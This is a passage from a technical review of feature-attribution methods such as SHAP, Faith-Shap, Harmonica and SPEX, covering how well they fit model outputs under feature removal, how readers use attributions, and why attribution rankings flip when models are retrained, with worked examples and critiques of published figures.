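The factor of 31.8 compares the errors of Integrated Hessians (1.368) and Harmonica-anchor (0.043) at radius 1. Harmonica-anchor fits a separate pairwise formula around each of nine randomly chosen sets of features. Zhang and colleagues say the comparison is with Integrated Gradients, but their tables give that method an error of 0.232, which is only 5.4 times as high as Harmonica-anchor's. If the output is a probability, Integrated Hessians did worse than always answering 0.5, which could never be off by more than 0.5.

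A low error at radius 1 is also easy to achieve. Suppose an additive formula weights each region by the drop in output when that region alone is missing, and its constant makes it exact for the whole picture. The formula has 17 terms and matches all 17 versions, so its error is 0. But its weights are last contributions, which are both 0 for "x₁ OR x₂", so a formula can fit perfectly at radius 1 and still make both features look irrelevant.

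### What the comparison rewards

Harmonica minimises the squared error over random removals, and the test with no limit measures almost exactly that. SHAP has a different aim. Kang and colleagues also found that SHAP predicts removals badly, and they call this unsurprising because Shapley values are meant to add up to the output.

The number of terms matters too. Pairwise Harmonica and Faith-Shap can use the same 137 terms, and with no limit on removals their errors were 0.169 and 0.210, a ratio of about 1.2. Faith-Shap was slightly better at radius 1. SHAP, with only 17 terms, also beat pairwise Harmonica at radius 1, and on two other image networks, ResNet-18 and VGG16, it also beat the version with triples.

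How the regions were removed affected the error more than which method was used. When Zhang and colleagues replaced missing regions with the average pixel value, the errors with no limit were 0.236 for SHAP and 0.116 for Harmonica with triples. When they blurred the regions, the errors fell to 0.048 and 0.022. Blurring probably preserves much of a region's content, so the output changes less and any formula predicts it better. An interpretation error is therefore hard to judge without knowing how much the output varies.

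#### The truthful gap

Zhang and colleagues also compared truthful gaps, which measure how much worse a formula is than the best readable one. Here "readable" allows all terms up to triples:

| Method | IMDb | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonica, triples | 0.174 | 0.246 |
| Harmonica, pairs | 0.540 | 0.660 |
| Faith-Shap | 15.528 | 0.430 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 7.005 | 0.474 |
| LIME | 5.343 | 0.738 |
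| SHAP | 1.390 | 2.023 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.438 | 1.848 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.948 | 175.368 |

They conclude that Harmonica outperforms all the other methods, but on ImageNet pairwise Harmonica did worse than both Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap. Only the version with triples beat them, and no other method in the table could use triples.

These numbers also cannot be truthful gaps as defined. The gap is part of the mean squared error over all removals, so it can never exceed that error. On IMDb, Faith-Shap's error over all removals was 0.074, which is about 0.006 when squared, but its reported gap is 15.5. The likely cause is a mistake in the appendix, which adds the coefficient errors and then squares the sum, whereas the definition squares each error and then adds the squares. Two errors of +0.1 and −0.1 should give 0.02, but the appendix formula gives 0. If all 697 coefficients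 were off by the same amount in the same direction, the result would be 697 times too large. The ranking therefore depends partly on how the errors cancel and is weak evidence for or against any of the methods.

### Faith-Shap

Faith-Shap fits interactions and keeps efficiency. Tsai and colleagues prove that such a fit is efficient exactly when the full and the empty set have infinite weight, so the formula must match the model at both. If the method must also be linear, treat interchangeable features alike and give nothing to features that never change the output, the only possible weighting of the other sets is the one used for the Shapley value.

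The insulin model shows what Faith-Shap does with an effect that is too large for the formula. A pairwise formula has no place for the dividend of −3 that belongs to all three signals together. Faith-Shap adds 0.5 to each single signal and −1.5 to each pair, which makes −3 in total. Shapley-Taylor, the older efficient method, leaves the single signals alone and gives each pair −1:

| | Constant | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | Sum without constant | Total squared error |
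|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pairwise fit | −0.375 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 4.75 | 1.125 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Faith-Shap has half the squared error of Shapley-Taylor here, but it is not obviously the better explanation. The Shapley-Taylor formula is 2C + 2AB, so signal C adds 2 units, and A and B add 2 more if both are present. A doctor could remember that. The formula is also right for A alone, B alone and C alone, while Faith-Shap is off by half a unit in each case.

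Tsai and colleagues give an example that favours Faith-Shap. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1 unit, but each pair loses p units through poor cooperation. When p = 0.2, the whole group produces 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. The Shapley value of every person is then 0, and Shapley-Taylor gives 0 to every person and every pair. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the example's values of 1 and −0.2. When p = 0.1, Shapley-Taylor gives the pairs a positive score, although each pair loses 0.1 units. Faith-Shap is clearly wrong only for a person working alone, who produces nothing but is predicted to produce 0.95 units.

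### Longer inputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX, their sparse Fourier method, on film reviews and two question-answering tasks, including HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They measured fit by R² over 10,000 random removals per input. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average output, and a negative value means worse than that.

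Their results also show what efficiency costs at a given number of terms. The Banzhaf value and its extension to interactions, Faith-Banzhaf, fit all removals equally and need not be exact anywhere. SHAP and Faith-Shap use the same terms but must match both ends:

| Input | Banzhaf | SHAP | Faith-Banzhaf, pairs | Faith-Shap, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
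| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | −0.25 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.63 | −19.14 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

On the reviews, requiring efficiency worsens the fit a lot when the formula includes only single words, but fairly little once it includes pairs. On HotpotQA the loss of fit remains large with pairs, and for the shortest texts, including them made it much larger. This is probably because the Shapley weighting gives little weight to texts with about half of their parts missing.

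SPEX can be used when there are too many pairs to list. For reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, it reached an R² of 0.71 with about 82 terms, compared with 0.59 for the Banzhaf value and −17.31 for SHAP. It needed about 43,000 model runs per review. It fit the shortest reviews perfectly, but used about 370 terms to explain 8 to 15 words.

If random removal gives each word of a 1,000-word review an even chance of staying, almost every altered version lacks between 450 and 550 words. A high R² across these versions shows that the formula predicts the model's output when about half the words are missing, but not necessarily when only one word is deleted.

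The later method ProxySPEX needs fewer model runs. Butler and colleagues gave each method between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs for an input with n features, or roughly 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 features. In that range, ProxySPEX fitted about 15% to 25% better on average than the LASSO, an additive fit with a penalty on large weights. SPEX matched the LASSO only when given more runs within that range. Allowing for interactions can therefore make the fit worse when there are too few runs to find them.

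### One function for both purposes

A person who wants to predict removals and a person who wants shares of the output can use the same fitted function. In the Fourier expansion, where features are 1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = 2 × Σ (coefficient of S) / |S|

where the sum runs over the sets S that contain i and have an odd number of members. Sets with an even number drop out because their product is the same for the full and the empty input, so they add nothing to the difference that efficiency divides.

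For signal A in the insulin model, the coefficients of a and abc are 0.625 and −0.375. Its Shapley value is 2 × (0.625 − 0.375/3) = 1, as before. The doctor can use the whole expansion to find the dose without C, and the Shapley formula to divide the 4 units.

The expansion is usually too long to keep in full. If we delete the last term, the Shapley values become 1.25, 1.25 and 2.25. They add up to 4.75, which is the right total for the shortened function but not for the model. *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) proves that, in general, the size of the dropped part limits how much the SHAP values can change. Users can check the total by running the model on the full and the empty input.

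Faith-Shap avoids the problem by matching the model exactly when all signals are present and when none are. If we split each of its pair terms equally between the two signals, A gets 0.5 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 1, B gets 1 and C gets 2. These are the model's Shapley values. The Shapley value is the best additive fit under Faith-Shap's weighting and constraints, so fitting pairs first and then simplifying gives the same result as fitting single features directly. One function can therefore estimate the effects of removals fairly well and also provide shares that add up to 4.

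Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2025), in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, use the same idea to save time. They first write the model as a short Fourier expansion, exactly for decision trees and approximately for other models, and then compute SHAP values from it with a closed formula. Because they build the expansion only once, each further explanation takes little computation. ProxySPEX's method for reading coefficients off trees comes from an earlier version of this work, *Amortized SHAP values via sparse Fourier function approximation* (2024). Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost*, likewise spread the computation over many queries, for models of biological sequences. In all this work, the choice between a good fit and efficiency is less stark than for a single list of numbers.

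### Evidence from outside the fit

If a formula is fitted to removals and then tested on removals of the same kind, the test shows only that it fits. Testing it on a task that the fitting did not optimise would give stronger evidence that it is a good explanation.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX by using it to choose a few features whose removal would change the output most. Its formula was fitted to random removals, in which about half of the features are missing, so this tests it on a different kind of removal. Removing the features it chose changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by additive methods. This is still a deletion test, so the usual doubts about unfamiliar inputs apply.

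Their other test is less closely tied to the fitting. They treated the attention heads of a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as features and measured its accuracy on history questions with some heads switched off. They then used the fitted formula to choose which heads to keep, and tested the reduced model on new questions. It was more accurate than models reduced using the LASSO or the best of 5,000 random choices. The formula captured something useful about the model, though pruning a network serves a different purpose from explaining an output to a person.

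Kang and colleagues describe a smaller case, in which a language model kept failing an altered trolley problem where the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. SPEX gave negative weights to many words in the last sentence, which mentions that the reader has not stretched before pulling the lever, even though this ought to make the right answer easier. When they deleted that sentence, accuracy rose from 11.8% to 20.8%. One successful prediction proves little, but many made in advance would be good evidence.

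Agreement with human labels is weaker evidence. HotpotQA labels the sentences needed to answer each question, and SPEX's top ten interactions contained more of these sentences than the top ten from rival methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) argues that the labels and SPEX's output are not directly comparable, because the labels are a flat list and SPEX returns combinations. The model may also have reached its answer from sentences that people did not label.

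Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, propose a check that doesn't require scoring explanations. They prove that SHAP is generally reliable only if the model has no interactions, and that Faith-Shap with pairs is generally reliable only if the model has no interactions among three or more features. Correlated features can count as interactions because Enouen and Liu use the conditional average. They therefore suggest training an additive model on the same data. If it is as accurate as the original, or can easily copy its predictions, SHAP is usually safe to use. Copying the predictions is the better test, since two equally accurate models can work differently. Enouen and Liu report that additive models, with or without pairs, often do as well as any other model on tabular data but do much worse at classifying birds in pictures.

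### What readers do with attributions

There is little direct evidence that real users add up attributions to predict an output, as the doctor in the insulin example does. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, reviews several studies of what they do instead:

- Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed and surveyed data scientists who used interpretability tools, including the SHAP software. Many misunderstood what the SHAP numbers represent, yet relied on them to decide whether a model was ready to use.
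- Passi and Jackson (2018) followed a corporate data-science team. In one meeting, managers decided that a model was useful because its most important features matched their business intuition.
- Weerts and colleagues (2019) found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

These users were deciding whether to trust a model, and a formula with a lower interpretation error would not obviously have helped them. The first study does suggest that many people read unwarranted meanings into the numbers, which is the danger that concerns Zhang and colleagues.

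Kumar and colleagues also draw on research into how people explain things to each other, which finds that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. Each marginal contribution is the answer to one such question, for example why the dose is 4 units rather than the 3 it would be without C. A Shapley value averages the answers to many such questions, most of which the user didn't ask. This is a good argument for what-if answers, but the doctor can get this one exactly, without a surrogate, by running the model once without C.

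Even a perfect fit may not be the explanation people want. Kumar and colleagues repeat an example about beetles that grow long wings if they live at a certain temperature, T, and have at least one of two mutations, M₁ and M₂. The formula TM₁ + TM₂ − TM₁M₂ is right for all eight combinations of these factors. But when asked why a beetle with both mutations has long wings, people tend to name the temperature, because the wings would be normal without it but would still be long without either one of the mutations.

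#### How many terms a person can read

None of these studies measured how many interaction terms a reader can use. The closest evidence Kumar and colleagues cite is an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018). People who saw the workings of a model with a few features were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. If a few features can overload people, 137 terms for a picture or 370 for a short sentence surely will.

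Pairs of features may be manageable when there are few of them. Enouen and Liu note that researchers still count models with pairs as interpretable because a heat map can show how two features act together. But 30 features form 435 pairs, so someone has to choose which maps to show.

Long formulas are easier to justify when software processes them. Finding the ten words whose removal would most change a verdict could take an enormous number of model runs. A program can instead search a fitted formula quickly and check the result with one more model run. The reader sees the ten words and doesn't need to look at the formula.

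## Whether efficiency makes attributions unstable when a model is retrained

When a company retrains a model on new data, the ranking of features by attribution can change even though the predictions barely change. Efficiency is an obvious possible cause, because if the total is fixed, one feature can gain credit only when another loses it.

### How equally good models come to disagree

Suppose an outcome equals x₁ + x₂ plus noise. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.98. Two training runs could produce these models:

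- First model: 1.1x₁ + 0.9x₂
- Second model: 0.9x₁ + 1.1x₂

Each model differs from x₁ + x₂ by 0.1(x₁ − x₂), which has a mean square of 0.01 × 2(1 − 0.98) = 0.0004. This extra error is about a ten-thousandth of the variance of x₁ + x₂, which is 3.96, so few tests would detect it. But for the input (1, 1), the Shapley values are 1.1 and 0.9 in the first model and 0.9 and 1.1 in the second.

Gradient-boosted trees can disagree for a similar reason. Each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on x₁, it uses up much of the signal that x₁ shares with x₂, so later trees gain less by splitting on x₂. Another random seed can favour x₂ instead. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads calculate that the feature used first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as the other, where ρ is the correlation, or 5.3 times as many at a correlation of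 0.9. In their simulations the ratio was only about 2 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three, but even a small advantage decides which feature ranks higher.

### Why one ranking cannot fit all the models

Caraker and colleagues define three properties that a ranking of features might have:

- **Faithful:** if one feature has a larger attribution than another in a model, the ranking puts it higher.
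- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair and leaves no ties.

The theorem states that if two models put a pair of features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the attributions are efficient, and efficiency plays no part in the theorem. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say x₁. If the ranking is also stable, it puts x₁ first for both models. But x₂ has the larger attribution in one of the models, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

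The argument depends mainly on the assumption that such models exist. This is easy to justify when two features are interchangeable in the data, because swapping the two inputs of any model that favours x₁ gives an equally accurate model that favours x₂. If the training procedure has no built-in preference for either feature, it should produce each kind of model half the time.

The theorem applies to every attribution method that gives the two features unequal scores. Both linear models above are additive, so the Banzhaf value, which is not efficient in general, gives the same attributions as the Shapley value, and they reverse in the same way.

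Caraker and colleagues extend the theorem to SHAP with the conditional average, provided the features have equal effects on the outcome. But counting reversals doesn't show how much the conditional average helps. For the input (1, 1), it shrinks the gap between the two attributions from 0.2 to (1 − 0.98) × 0.2 = 0.004. The first model's attributions become 1.002 and 0.998, and the second model's are the reverse. The order still changes, but most readers would call both results a tie. The paper's experiments don't test this, because they use the SHAP software's "interventional" mode, which the researchers acknowledge does not exactly implement the conditional average.

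### How often the order changes

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They ranked features by average absolute SHAP value and examined pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one such pair had a flip rate above 10%, meaning that more than a tenth of the models reversed the order found by the others. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

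A dataset counts toward the 68% if it has even one unstable pair, so the figure does not mean that most rankings are unreliable. Datasets with many features also have many more pairs that could be unstable.

Correlation alone does not cause reversals. In data on breast tumours, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their flip rate was 48%, close to a coin toss. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance had a flip rate of 2%. In data from the loan company Lending Club, three pairs were correlated and none was unstable.

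Some of the measured instability came from the test cases rather than the models. The breast cancer experiment originally split the data differently for each seed, and 37% of all pairs were unstable. With the same split for every seed, 23% were. Random sampling by the explainer can also reverse pairs. Caraker and colleagues checked this with neural networks. Across 20 trained networks, 87% of pairs were unstable, but when they explained a single network 20 times with different background samples, only 11% were.

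#### Reasons for refusing a loan

These rankings describe importance over a whole dataset. Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations of single predictions are at least as unstable on average, but they assume the gap between two features is the same for each prediction as it is overall. A simulation of lending decisions gives more direct evidence.

US lenders must give refused applicants the main reasons for the decision. A simulation had 10,000 applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated features. The researchers trained 25 models and identified the top reason for each refusal. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on the model. It switched most often between salary and bonus.

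This matters more to an applicant than a reshuffled chart, because "your salary is too low" and "your bonus is too low" suggest different remedies. But the rate depends heavily on the set-up. The correlation here was 0.7, while in a similar example with income and debt-to-income ratio, the researchers report that no reasons changed at correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 and 28% changed at 0.9.

### What a fixed total does to the differences

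None of these results shows that efficiency is to blame. Caraker and colleagues examine that question separately. Take m features whose attributions vary but always add up to the same total. Let each attribution have variance σ² and each pair have covariance c. The total never varies, so

0 = mσ² + m(m − 1)c, which gives c = −σ²/(m − 1)

The attributions are therefore negatively correlated, and the difference between any two of them has the variance

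Var(φⱼ − φₖ) = 2σ² − 2c = 2σ² × m/(m − 1)

If the attributions varied independently, the variance of the difference between any two would be 2σ². Fixing their total multiplies this variance by m/(m − 1), which is 2 for two features, 1.5 for three and close to 1 for a large group. A larger variance makes two features with similar average attributions more likely to swap ranks.

The published result assumes equal variances but doesn't state that, with more than two features, the covariances must also be equal. Two features have only one covariance, so the condition isn't needed there. Suppose there are four features, the attributions of the first two always change by equal and opposite amounts, those of the last two do the same, and the two pairs are independent. The total is fixed, but the difference between two attributions has a variance of 4σ² within each pair and 2σ² for the four combinations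 across pairs. The average over all six combinations is 2.67σ², as the formula predicts, but none of them has that variance.

The result also holds only if the total attribution for the correlated group is fixed. Efficiency fixes only the total for all features, so credit can still move between the group and the other features.

Even where the formula holds, it doesn't show that making attributions efficient would change their order. Suppose two attributions vary independently, each with variance s², and we shift both by the same amount so that they add up to a fixed total. Their difference stays the same, and so does their ranking, while each attribution's variance falls to s²/2. The variance of the difference is now twice what the formula's comparison would predict for independent attributions, but only because the individual attributions vary less.

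#### From one model to several

The calculation applies to a single model. Efficiency requires each retrained model's attributions to add up to that model's own output minus its own baseline output. These totals can differ from model to model, and so can the correlated group's share of them. The rankings above also use absolute values averaged over cases, which need not add up to a fixed total. Caraker and colleagues conclude that the negative correlation does not, in general, carry over to retrained models.

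Attributions can still shift between features when a model is retrained. The two linear models both return 2 for the input (1, 1), so under efficiency x₂'s attribution rises by as much as x₁'s falls. But the attributions move in opposite directions because the weights do, and a method without efficiency would show the same change.

Caraker and colleagues also compared SHAP with permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much worse the model performs. Its scores do not have to add up to any particular total. On the breast cancer data, 41% of pairs were unstable under SHAP and 91% under permutation importance. The researchers think SHAP, the efficient method, was more stable because it averages over many sets of features.

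The comparison is evidence against efficient methods being especially unstable, but it does not isolate the effect of efficiency, because the two methods also differ in what they measure and how much random noise they add. Comparing Shapley and Banzhaf values on the same retrained models would be a better test. Efficiency could still reduce stability indirectly, since it rules out the Banzhaf value, which Wang and Jia found more stable when the value function itself is noisy.

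### Redundant features and the reliability index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) state in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* that SHAP satisfies efficiency and symmetry but fails when features are redundant, meaning that they carry the same information, such as a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. They propose an Explanation Reliability Index, equal to 1/(1 + D), where D is the average distance between an explanation before and after a small change. The index is 1 if the explanation does not change. Separate versions cover input noise, redundant features, model updates, shifts in the data and changes over time.

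The version for redundant features merges a feature with its near-duplicate, deletes the duplicate's score from the old explanation, and compares the result with the new explanation. An efficient and symmetric method is bound to do badly. Suppose two duplicates contribute equally to an output of 2, with a baseline of 0. Each gets a score of 1. After the merger, the remaining feature produces the whole output and gets 2, but the test compares this with the 1 left after the deletion. Adding the duplicates' scores instead of deleting one would remove the difference.

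When SHAP uses the plain average over the data, it can also give identical features different attributions. This happens for the model f = x₁ when x₁ and x₂ are identical. Sengupta and colleagues accept that conditional sampling may avoid this.

Their experiments also measured how far explanations drifted between successive versions of a model:

| Method | Brain recordings (EEG) | Activity sensors | Electricity demand |
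|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| SHAP | 0.84 | −0.29 | 0.56 |
| Permutation importance | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Random scores | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The efficient methods at the top of the table do not consistently drift more than permutation importance, but the table is weak evidence. The SHAP figure for activity sensors is negative, which a distance cannot be, so it must be an error or a different kind of measurement. Random scores also drifted less than SHAP on the other two datasets.

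Perfect stability is also easy to achieve, since an explainer that always returns the same numbers scores 1. Sengupta and colleagues stress that reliability is necessary but not sufficient. Their method, MCIR, has zero drift by construction. MCIR scores each feature by the information it adds once its most correlated neighbours are known. If two features are exact duplicates, neither adds information once the other is known, so both score 0 even if the model uses no other features.

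Other stability scores do not involve retraining. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure how similar SHAP values are for inputs with the same label, such as two favourable film reviews. Two reviews can be favourable for different reasons, so correct explanations of them need not be similar.

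### Averaging over models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training several models with different seeds, calculating each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averaging the results across models. They call this DASH. With M independent models, the variance of the average is 1/M of the variance for a single model. In one simulation, averaging over 25 models cut the flip rate from 16–19% to 3–4%.

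Close pairs need many more models. Let Δ be the average gap between two features and σ the standard deviation of that gap across models. To keep the chance of a reversed order at 5% or less, one needs about 2.71σ²/Δ² models. For worst perimeter and worst area, the gap is about 0.15 standard deviations, which means about 120 models. The measured flip rates for this pair were:

| Models averaged | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
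|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 44.8% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 29.8% | 0% |

Averaging over ten models made no difference, and with 25 the pair still flipped 29.8% of the time. The 0% for 50 models is probably an artefact, because the researchers had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 would contain the same ones. By their formula, about 14% of independent averages over 50 models should still have the wrong order.

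If two features are exactly equal in importance, averaging brings their scores closer together but can't settle their order, however many models are averaged. Someone has to declare a tie. Caraker and colleagues do so when the gap between the scores is less than 1.96 standard errors, and the averaged ranking is stable because it leaves tied features unordered.

Training 25 models takes about 25 times as much computation as training one. To reduce this, Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five and adding more only for pairs that remain in doubt. The average also may not describe the model in use. If one model refused an applicant for a low salary, the applicant would learn which features matter on average across 25 models, 24 of which had no part in the decision. For debugging a particular model, the researchers recommend showing its own SHAP values with a warning that they are unstable.

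#### Explaining the average model

The averaged scores in DASH do not add up to any model's output, because they are averages of absolute values. Averages of signed SHAP values do add up. Let f̄ be the model whose output is the average of the M models' outputs. If all the models use the same rule and the same data for removing features, the value function of f̄ is the average of their value functions. Because the Shapley value is linear, it doesn't matter whether we average before or after calculating it:

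φᵢ(f̄) = [φᵢ(f₁) + … + φᵢ(f_M)] / M

The averaged attributions are therefore the Shapley values of the average model, and they are efficient for that model. For the two linear models and the input (2, 1), the numbers are:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2.2 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Second model | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The last row explains the average model exactly, but if the first model makes the decisions, the explanation is 0.1 short. So a company that wants both stable and efficient attributions can use the ensemble for its predictions as well as its explanations. It then has to run all M models for every case and average their outputs on the scale that the attributions use. If the SHAP values explain log-odds, for example, the ensemble has to average log-odds rather than probabilities.

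A company that keeps a single model can report one total for each group of correlated features, as Caraker and colleagues also suggest. Efficiency is useful here because, for the input (1, 1), both linear models give x₁ and x₂ a total of 2, however they divide it. The signs also matter for this sum. If the two features are almost identical, a model with weights of 3 and −1 makes nearly the same predictions, and its signed attributions still add up to 2, but their absolute values add up to 4.
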